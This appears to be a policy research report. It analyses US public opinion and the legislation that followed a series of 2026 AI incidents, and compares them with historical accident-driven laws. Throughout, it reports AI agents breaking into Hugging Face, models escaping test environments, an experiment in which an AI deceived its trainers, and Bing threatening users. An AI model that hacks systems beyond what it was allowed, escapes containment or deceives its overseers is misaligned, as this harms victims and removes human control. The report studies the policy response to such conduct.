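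### The priority people give to AI

The clearest change in 2026 was that more people saw AI as a political priority. Navigator asked respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. If each poll interviewed 1,000 people, even the smallest of these increases would be unlikely to occur by chance.

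The share grew by four points in the eight months to August and by ten points in the next two months. That timing fits the incidents reasonably well, but it also fits the approach of the election. AI was still far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 percent chose, and about level with crime and taxes.

People can become more politically interested in AI without becoming more negative about it. Legislators learn little from a voter's support for regulation if that voter would never think of it on election day. But a voter who gives AI priority may want the government to promote it, so answers about AI's priority and about regulation are best read together.

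### How many people had heard

An incident can't directly change the views of people who have never heard of it. Navigator's finding that 83 percent of Americans were hearing news about AI is the closest of these results to a measure of awareness, but that news included medical advances, job losses and executives' speeches. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face breach, though the groups were too small to produce a national estimate.

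The shift in a national average is the share of people who heard about an incident multiplied by its average effect on them:

national change = h × d

If 20 percent of people had heard of the breach and it made them 10 percentage points more likely to expect harm from AI, the national figure would rise by only 2 points. Quinnipiac's margin of error for a change is 4.7 points, so the effect on those who had heard would have to be about 24 points before the poll could reliably distinguish it from chance. Quinnipiac's flat result is therefore compatible with a strong reaction among a minority.

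Comparing people who had heard of the incidents with people who had not would probably overstate the incidents' effect on concern about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. People who know a lot about AI were presumably also the most likely to hear about the July breach, so they would probably have been more worried than others in September even without it.

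### Other causes at the same time

Public attention was divided between the incidents and several other worries about AI, of which jobs were the most important before the summer. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 people from May 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, most younger and older adults expected fewer jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found the same worry in late June.

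Data centers were another local and financial grievance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans opposed a data center in their community by 65 to 24 percent, and most opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. Anxiety about AI was also more common among people with economic worries. In Navigator's October survey, 49 percent of those worried about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of those who were confident.

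In September, executives called for a slowdown and some researchers resigned from AI companies with public warnings, so a poll from late September measures the combined effect of all this. Roser's collection was published on November 16, but its newest survey, by Ipsos, ran from October 9 to 13, so the collection can't show whether opinion settled after the election.

Statistical adjustment can't easily separate these causes, because some of them were partly results of the incidents. Amodei, for example, cited the attack on Hugging Face in arguing for a slower pace. Suppose the breach directly raised concern by 1 point and also prompted warnings from executives that raised it by another 3. An analyst who adjusted for the warnings would credit the breach with only 1 of the 4 points it caused. Without that adjustment, the analyst might credit the incidents with the effect of warnings that executives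 would have given anyway.

Comparing responses collected closer together helps a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers a survey of 1,320 adults that ran from June 16 to July 19, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Researchers could compare people who answered before and after the announcement. But only a few days of interviews remained, OpenAI had not yet been named, and people who answer a survey late often differ from those who answer right away.

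The Annenberg Public Policy Center's questions are more valuable as a baseline for future polls because the center asked them in February and March, almost exactly when the disclosures began. Seventeen percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, and 42 percent expected a negative one. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* also reported that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

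### An experiment that could isolate the effect

Researchers could avoid the problem of simultaneous events by randomly choosing who reads about the incidents. Everyone in the study would have lived through the same election and heard the same speeches, so any systematic difference between the groups would come from what the researchers showed them.

To test the effect of repetition, they would also vary the number of incidents. To keep the amount of reading equal, each participant might read six short news stories, with none, one, two or four about AI incidents and the rest about unrelated subjects. The incidents should be about equally serious, because participants who read four from a mixed pool would be more likely to see the worst one. Unlike Lee and Kim's data-leak experiment, this design could separate the effect of the number of incidents from that of their seriousness. Among participants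 who read about more than one incident, some would see incidents at a single developer and others at different developers, which would show whether people blame the firm or the industry.

After reading, participants would answer separate questions about concern, trust in the companies, regulation and political priority. Let C₀, C₁ and C₂ be the average level of concern in the groups that read about no incidents, one and two. The first incident's effect is C₁ − C₀ and the second's is C₂ − C₁. If people become habituated, the second is smaller, so researchers would need to test this difference:

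(C₂ − C₁) − (C₁ − C₀) = C₂ − 2C₁ + C₀

This takes a large study. Suppose answers on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference. They need about 880 people in each group to detect the first incident's effect, but about 2,650 to detect a 0.2-point difference between the effects of the first and second incidents. Three groups of that size would require roughly 7,900 people, which is feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed almost twice as many.

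Their study also offers a better way to measure support for regulation when nearly everyone says they favor it. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that randomly combined an emphasis on safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. They chose proposals that emphasized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that emphasized innovation. If that gap were wider among people who had read about four incidents than among those who had read about one, repetition would have made people more willing to give up innovation for safety.

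The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants have to read stories they might ignore at home, and an effect measured five minutes later may be gone in two weeks, so researchers should question them again. Many participants will also have heard of the incidents already, including people in the group that reads about none, so the experiment would understate the effect on people hearing the news for the first time. Researchers could reduce this problem by using less familiar incidents or by having the study ready before the next disclosure.

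Researchers can use an experiment to estimate d, the effect on people who learn of an incident, but they need a panel study to estimate h, the share of people who learn of it. In a panel study, they question the same people repeatedly, so they can see whose views changed and ask which incidents those people remember. Pew interviewed 3,488 members of its standing panel between June 22 and 28, less than a month before the Hugging Face announcement, and could ask them the same questions again.

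## How accident series lead to new law

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before the summer of 2026, but a legislature can leave a popular demand unmet for decades. Political scientists have studied what a law needs besides public support to pass, and how much an accident contributes.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known theory comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and published a book about it in 1984. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarizes the theory, which describes three "streams" that run through government largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, either because a figure such as the unemployment rate gets worse or because a disaster happens. In the proposal stream, specialists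 work out what the government could do. The politics stream includes the national mood, elections and changes of government.

A policy window opens when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to act, all at the same time. Lobbyists, officials and legislators who already favor a proposal then try to attach it to the problem. Kingdon adapted this idea from a 1972 model of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes that model's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

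Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may need to produce a solution before policymakers notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. Most opportunities for new policy pass before anyone uses them. But a government can act quickly when the text is ready. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and according to Birkland, the political right had wanted most of its provisions for years.

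### What a single accident can do

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that pushes a problem up the agenda. Birkland narrowed the term to events that are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He called them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell how much attention one will attract until it has happened.

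The AI incidents of 2026 fit this definition poorly, because OpenAI and Google knew of some of them months before the public did. When a firm learns of an accident before everyone else, it has time to prepare its account.

Visible damage also affects how an industry responds. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss Three Mile Island, which had done no visible damage. It argued that the accident was a success because the plant's backup systems had worked. Google's explanation that its models stopped whenever they recognized a real company resembles this argument.

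An accident can attract attention without governments learning much from it. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland sorts official responses into five patterns. A government may change its policy at once without investigating, as with the Patriot Act. It may publish a superficial report, as the White House did after Hurricane Katrina. It may adopt changes that have little to do with its investigation, as when the United States created the Department of Homeland Security two days before the commission on the September 11 attacks. It may investigate carefully and then do nothing. Finally, it may investigate carefully and make changes that match its findings, as when NASA began inspecting heat shields more closely after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Birkland calls the reports from the first three patterns "fantasy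 learning documents" and considers those patterns common.

The law passed after an accident may also depend more on the legislature's powers than on the accident's cause. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding. Congress chose harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it could easily pass.

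### How attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people become confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. Gradually they realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, and their attention shifts to another problem. After that, interest revives only occasionally. But agencies and programs created while the public was alarmed usually outlast the public's interest.

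Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, was caused by arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself. AI break-ins meet the first two conditions, since they have had few victims and more than a billion people use AI. They may meet the third as they lose their novelty.

The cycle gives opponents of a new law a reason to delay. Birkland observes that groups defending existing rules can often just wait until the pressure to "do something" eases and the costs become clearer.

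### What repetition adds

A second accident can give lawmakers another chance to act when attention to the first faded too soon. It also makes the first harder to defend as an isolated case, because, as Kingdon argued, two events close together can suggest a trend where one may look like a fluke. In his interviews, transport specialists mentioned air crashes only in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the DC-10 crash in Chicago the following May. The time between accidents also lets advocates draft a bill and find supporters for it.

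A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If each accident opens a window, and each window has a probability q of producing a law, the probability of at least one law after n accidents is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that a single accident leads to a new law, is 20 percent, the chance that at least one of three accidents does so is 49 percent. If determined opponents can block almost any bill and q is 1 percent, the chance after three accidents is 3 percent. In practice q changes from one accident to the next, rising when a proposal is better prepared and falling when the public gets bored. Birkland suggests that events may stop focusing attention altogether if they become frequent.

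### Flixborough, Seveso and the European directive

In June 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. On July 10, 1976, a plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Nobody died, but the dioxin contaminated the surrounding land, and the authorities had to slaughter many animals.

After Flixborough, the British government set up a committee on major industrial hazards, which had almost finished its proposal when the Seveso accident happened. It reported two months later, in September 1976, and recommended that firms notify the authorities of dangerous sites and survey the hazards there. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)* (2012) concludes that this proposal influenced the European directive. The Netherlands passed its own law in 1977.

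The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards* (1979) named four accidents as examples of the need for tighter control: Flixborough in England, Beek in the Netherlands, and Seveso and Manfredonia in Italy. After a further accident, in Germany in 1979, the European Parliament called for a proposal "with all speed". The Commission also had an economic reason to act, because national rules differed so much that they distorted competition between firms. The accidents created the pressure for a law, and the wish for a common market helped explain why it should be European.

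Governments adopted the directive on June 24, 1982, almost six years after Seveso. They had agreed on most of it within a year of first discussing it. The main exception was a provision on their responsibilities toward neighboring countries, which took another 18 months to settle. France objected because it feared that similar rules might later apply to its nuclear power stations.

Later accidents led to faster changes. After the Bhopal disaster, the European Community added chemicals to the directive and lowered the quantities at which it applied. After a warehouse in Basel spilled chemicals into the Rhine in 1986, the Community extended the directive to more storage sites. Each amendment took a little over two years, probably because governments only had to adjust a system they had already accepted. A replacement directive in 1996 let authorities shut down sites that failed to file the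 required safety reports. Accidents in Romania, the Netherlands and France in 2000 and 2001 led to another expansion in 2003.

The directive's effect on safety is harder to judge. The Commission credits it with a significant reduction in the risk of major accidents, according to Eunews (2026), but the Commission is assessing its own law. In the 1990s, the Commission found that firms could have prevented 95 percent of 130 major accidents since 1982 by applying existing knowledge and proper management. Governments were also slow to plan for emergencies. Only about a third of the most hazardous sites had an emergency plan for the surrounding area in 2002, though 91 percent did by the end of 2008.

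### Bhopal, Institute and the right to know

The Bhopal disaster of December 1984 hurt other chemical firms' share prices and first affected American law at the local level. Within days, the Ohio cities of Akron and Canton required firms to disclose the dangerous chemicals they kept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety*. Massachusetts had passed a "right-to-know" law the summer before, so advocates had a model. In early 1985, a bipartisan group of House members proposed federal bills.

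In August 1985, another Union Carbide plant leaked a pesticide ingredient, this time in Institute, West Virginia. Nobody died, but more than 150 people needed medical attention, according to Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*. Before this leak, opponents could argue that Bhopal was a badly run plant in a distant country, but now the company had had a serious leak in the United States too.

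On December 10, 1985, the House voted 212 to 211 for an amendment requiring businesses to report routine chemical emissions. The bill already required firms to tell the public about some 400 extremely toxic chemicals, and the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported that the amendment greatly broadened this requirement. The League of Conservation Voters, which supported the amendment, cited the outcry over Bhopal in its *1985 Scorecard Vote* (1985). The vote was so close that the leak at Institute may have decided the result, but so may many other things, including which members were absent.

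The amendment was also part of a bill to renew Superfund, the toxic waste program, whose funding had expired that fall. This gave Congress a reason to pass the bill whatever it thought about the right to know. The law took effect in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal and 14 months after Institute. EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA* says both accidents led to the law. In December 2006 the agency allowed more firms to file a shorter, less informative report, but Congress reversed this in 2009.

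### The 737 MAX and aircraft certification

Three weeks before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, a new law encouraged the FAA to delegate more aircraft certification to manufacturers. The political mood therefore favored less oversight, and the first crash did little to change it while people still suspected the airline was at fault. Congress held its first hearing on the Boeing 737 MAX on March 27, 2019, 17 days after the second crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

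Advocates had no bill ready. The House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, while relatives attended hearings carrying photographs of the dead. In December 2020, Congress attached a certification law to a large spending bill. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about software that, like MCAS, can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also forbids them from improperly pressuring employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Both rules correspond to failures that investigators had found, which makes the law a good example of Birkland's fifth pattern.

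Congress later relaxed part of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not yet received approval for two versions of the MAX that lacked such a system, and it warned that it might cancel the larger one. Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements. By then the MAX had been back in service for two years, and lawmakers were paying more attention to the cost of the rule, much as Downs would have predicted.

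### Data breaches and the missing federal law

California's data breach law took effect in July 2003 and required companies to tell residents when someone stole their personal information. Lawmakers passed it after hackers broke into a state database holding the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold records to criminals posing as customers, at first notified only Californians. Officials in other states demanded that their residents be notified too, and most states passed similar laws within a few years. South Dakota and Alabama were the last, in March 2018.

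Hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, which disclosed the breach in September 2017. Large breaches had already happened repeatedly by then, and members of Congress had been introducing federal notification bills since 2003. Congress still did not pass a general federal breach law after the Equifax disclosure.

Many companies wanted a federal law, but only if it replaced the dozens of different state laws. Consumer groups and state attorneys general opposed any federal law that would override stronger state rules. Each side preferred no federal law to the other's bill. The states' earlier success had made a federal law less urgent and created new opponents to it. Congress did make credit freezes free in May 2018, but in a bill that mainly loosened banking rules.

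### Comparing the cases

The table measures the time to enactment from the first and second accidents in each pair, rounded to whole months.

| | Seveso Directive | US right-to-know law | 737 MAX law | State breach laws | Federal breach law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 28, then 0 | 3,000 to 10,000, then 0 | 189, then 157 | None known | None known |
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | Yes, with active families | Few | Few |
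| Ready bill | Outline by 1976 | State and local models | No | California's law | Yes, since 2003 |
| Organized opposition | France, on one provision | Industry | Weak by 2020 | Scattered | Strong, over state powers |
| Months to enactment | 97 and 71 | 22 and 14 | 26 and 22 | About 15 years for all 50 states | Not enacted |
| Later weakening | Mostly strengthened | In 2006, reversed in 2009 | In 2022 | Mostly strengthened | None to weaken |

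The number of deaths is a poor guide to how fast a law passes. Bhopal killed far more people than the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the American laws that followed each disaster took about the same time to pass. Having a bill ready helps, but the MAX law passed without one, and Congress had many ready after the Equifax data breach and did not act.

In the first three columns, the easiest excuse for the first accident did not apply to the second. Seveso was in a different country from Flixborough, Institute was in a different country from Bhopal, and the two 737 MAX crashes involved different airlines, Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. If this is why a second accident is persuasive, another AI break-in during a hacking test should add less pressure than the Medicare intrusion, which happened outside such a test. But breaches at hospitals, retailers and government agencies had already removed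 every such excuse before Equifax. Repetition can show that a problem is real and widespread, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to regulate it. This explanation is tentative because there are only five cases, and they also differ in period, country and industry.

### The accidents that changed nothing

Historians of regulation usually start with a law and look back for the accident that caused it. Suppose five out of 100 series of accidents lead to a law. A researcher who studies only those five may conclude that accidents often lead to laws, even though the other 95 led to none. Birkland acknowledges a version of this problem in his own field, where scholars tend to choose policy areas prone to disasters.

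The chemical industry gives a rough idea of how many accidents such histories leave out. Barnett and King's study covered 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Congress passed two major laws on preventing or preparing for chemical accidents in that period, in 1986 and 1990. Several accidents can contribute to one law, so these figures do not give the odds that a single accident will lead to one, but most of the 92 clearly did not change federal law.

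Even shocking events can fail to produce a law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed a more modest gun law in June 2022, a month after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde ten days apart. Having two shootings so close together may have helped, but there had already been many others, including many other pairs.

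An accident can also get credit for a change that was already happening. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, concluded that the American nuclear power industry's political support had collapsed by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth. Some laws also pass without a disaster, such as the one Massachusetts enacted before Bhopal.

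### The dispute over AI warning shots

Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that an accident works as a warning only if people already have a picture of the danger, quickly recognize that the accident confirms it, and know what to do next. She therefore rejects the idea, held by some people who fear an AI catastrophe, that smaller disasters will come first and alarm governments into acting. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

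Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. News comes out one hospital at a time, and one hospital blames a power failure while another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and the next such case seems familiar. She also gives a real example. Safety researchers had long said that an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development, but when an Anthropic experiment produced such behavior, experts argued about whether it counted.

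A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can treat it as proof that things are fine. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Because it could not carry out the threats, people found them funny, and the company patched the problem. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, defended a weaker form of the hopeful view. He wrote that political science supports the idea that shocks open opportunities for change, but that using them takes a lot of groundwork. He considered the release of ChatGPT such a shock because it led to a flurry of policymaking, but noted that little of it lasted.

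Seveso is the best historical evidence that an accident can lead to a major law without killing anyone, but it came two years after 28 people died at Flixborough. The leak at Institute also killed nobody, and it followed Bhopal. In both cases, an accident that killed nobody added to the pressure that a deadly one had created. Nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents of 2026, so these cases don't show that those incidents would have the same effect on their own.

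The Lion Air crash supports Elmore's claim that people misread accidents. The histories give less support to her remedy of educating the public in advance. Investigators and a second crash corrected the mistake about the MAX, and in Europe a small committee of experts had the proposal ready. Preparing officials and draft laws seems to have mattered at least as much as preparing voters. Public understanding is also not enough to produce new law, since few people misunderstood what had happened at Equifax.

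Gwern's argument describes the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island very well. But regulation still became stricter, because those who saw the accident as a success could not persuade everyone else. A warning can lead to new law without convincing the people most determined to dismiss it. In December 1985, convincing 212 members of the House was enough.

Time may be a bigger obstacle for AI than for the other industries. The two American laws came 22 and 26 months after the first accident. At that pace, a law following Hugging Face's July 2026 announcement would arrive between May and September 2028. Chemical plants and airliners change little in two years, but AI models improve so quickly that a bill written around the incidents of 2026 could be out of date before it passed.

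## What lawmakers did after the 2026 incidents

After Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that it had been hacked, members of Congress proposed licensing frontier models, shutting down dangerous ones, stationing government evaluators inside AI companies and prosecuting companies whose agents hack others. As of December 4, Congress had passed none of these proposals. California enacted two AI safety laws in September, but its legislators had begun work on both in 2025.

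In 2026, AI incidents prompted legislators to write new bills and won support for bills they had already written.

### Bills that were already waiting

Congress was debating AI safety well before the incidents. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) described several bills that would impose safety rules or offset job losses. The main dispute was over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted almost unanimously to drop a provision, backed by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, that would have blocked state AI rules. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were trying again by November.

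In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create an Energy Department program that would test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. A year later they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the damage agents could do.

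The FRONTIER Act also predates the public disclosures. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office says feedback from the advocacy group Public Knowledge led to a rewrite that limited preemption to catastrophic risks and left states free to regulate child safety and privacy.

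Trahan and Obernolte introduced the rewritten bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists the bill's main duties as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size. The other sponsors were two Republicans and two Democrats, including Erin Houchin of Indiana, who cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

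PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another bill, introduced on June 25, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities.

### New bills from July to October

Also on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including a loss of control. Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and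 incidents the law covered.

Lieu and Moran had probably started earlier, since two days is very little time to draft such a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. A kill switch had already appeared in a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for organizations that use agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and an up-to-date list of every agent. They would be voluntary for most organizations,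 though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already introduced a bill to have independent bodies vet companies that sell agents.

Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican Senators Katie Britt and James Lankford followed with a transparency bill on September 24. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

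On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The Hugging Face breach had left open whether the law treats an agent's break-in as its company's act, and the bill would settle at least part of that question. Hawley was also investigating the breach through a Senate subcommittee. He had sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due the day he introduced the bill, according to LaCasse.

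### Stronger proposals after the election

On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents". The three had released a fuller discussion draft by early December. On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act.

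*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to check models.

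The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

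The table shows which federal proposals had a known earlier version.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Version before July 2026 | Latest step by December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Federal testing program | Bill of September 2025 | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Draft of June 2026 | Introduced July 23, revised in November |
| Lieu–Moran | Kill switch and shutdown orders | None known | Introduced July 23 |
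| Stop Rogue AI Act | Security standards for agents | None known | Introduced September 3 |
| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford | Disclosure by AI companies | None known | Announced September 24 |
| Hawley–Murphy | Liability for agents' hacking | None known | Introduced by October 1 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and standards | None known | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None known | Announced December 3 |

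The Stop Rogue AI Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill are the most likely to have been prompted by the incidents, because both address agents acting without permission. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also cited the incidents, but the bill's limits on the pace of development respond to a broader fear about AI that builds its own successors.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and other causes

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. On September 10 the news site Semafor reported that Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate. According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill and that it was the only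 realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterms.

The resignation can't have been the origin of the whole proposal. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites aides who said the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon may have made the Senate's leaders treat the bill more urgently, but any added urgency did not last long enough to get it passed before the election. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills under consideration in December.

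The timing partly supports the people who credited Coxon. Individual members introduced bills in the seven weeks between OpenAI's admission and Coxon's resignation, but the clearest signs of interest from Senate leaders came after it. Solender credits the "doomsday warnings" of current and former AI company employees with reviving existing bills, including those of Lieu and Trahan. But Congress is usually away for most of August, so its leaders had little opportunity to respond to the July disclosures before Coxon resigned. People close to a negotiation may also give too much weight to the most recent event.

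The two causes are hard to separate. A warning that companies could lose control of AI is easier to believe after agents have attacked Hugging Face without their developer noticing. In a September 13 essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) mentioned both that week's warnings and developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents". Hawley and Blumenthal's letter emphasized the hacking. News of Coxon's resignation might have faded in days if there had been no incidents that year, but the incidents alone might have led to the Senate talks later or not at all.

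Some bills had other causes. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track how well AI systems do AI research. Whitesides's office describes it as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Counting every AI bill after July 16 as a response to the break-ins would therefore wrongly include this one. In September, Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown, which also gave members of Congress political cover because they could now say that the industry itself wanted limits.

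In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls. Some legislators might see this as another reason to pass a law, one with clearer powers and procedures, while others might think the government already had enough power. President Trump took the second position in September, writing that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

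The midterms probably affected the timing and content of the later bills. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. In July Trahan needed Republican support to move a bill through a Republican House, and the resulting bill overrode some state laws. By December her revised version left stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte was no longer a formal sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from all three bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The incidents may have helped cause that shift, but the change of majority would have given Democrats less reason to compromise even without them.

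### California and governments abroad

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). LaCasse reports that by September 10, Newsom had signed two more California bills. Under Senate Bill 813, a state agency will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029. Both bills had been before the legislature since 2025, so they might have passed without the incidents.

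The state's next step is better evidence that the incidents mattered. On November 18, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links the recommendations to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments, more than developers and victims had publicly described in any detail.

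Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, and neither of the bills he signed in September included one. His administration therefore changed its position when it supported shutdown powers in November. The change also suited him politically, since the announcement attacked Trump for leaving regulation to the companies. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into bills before they could become law.

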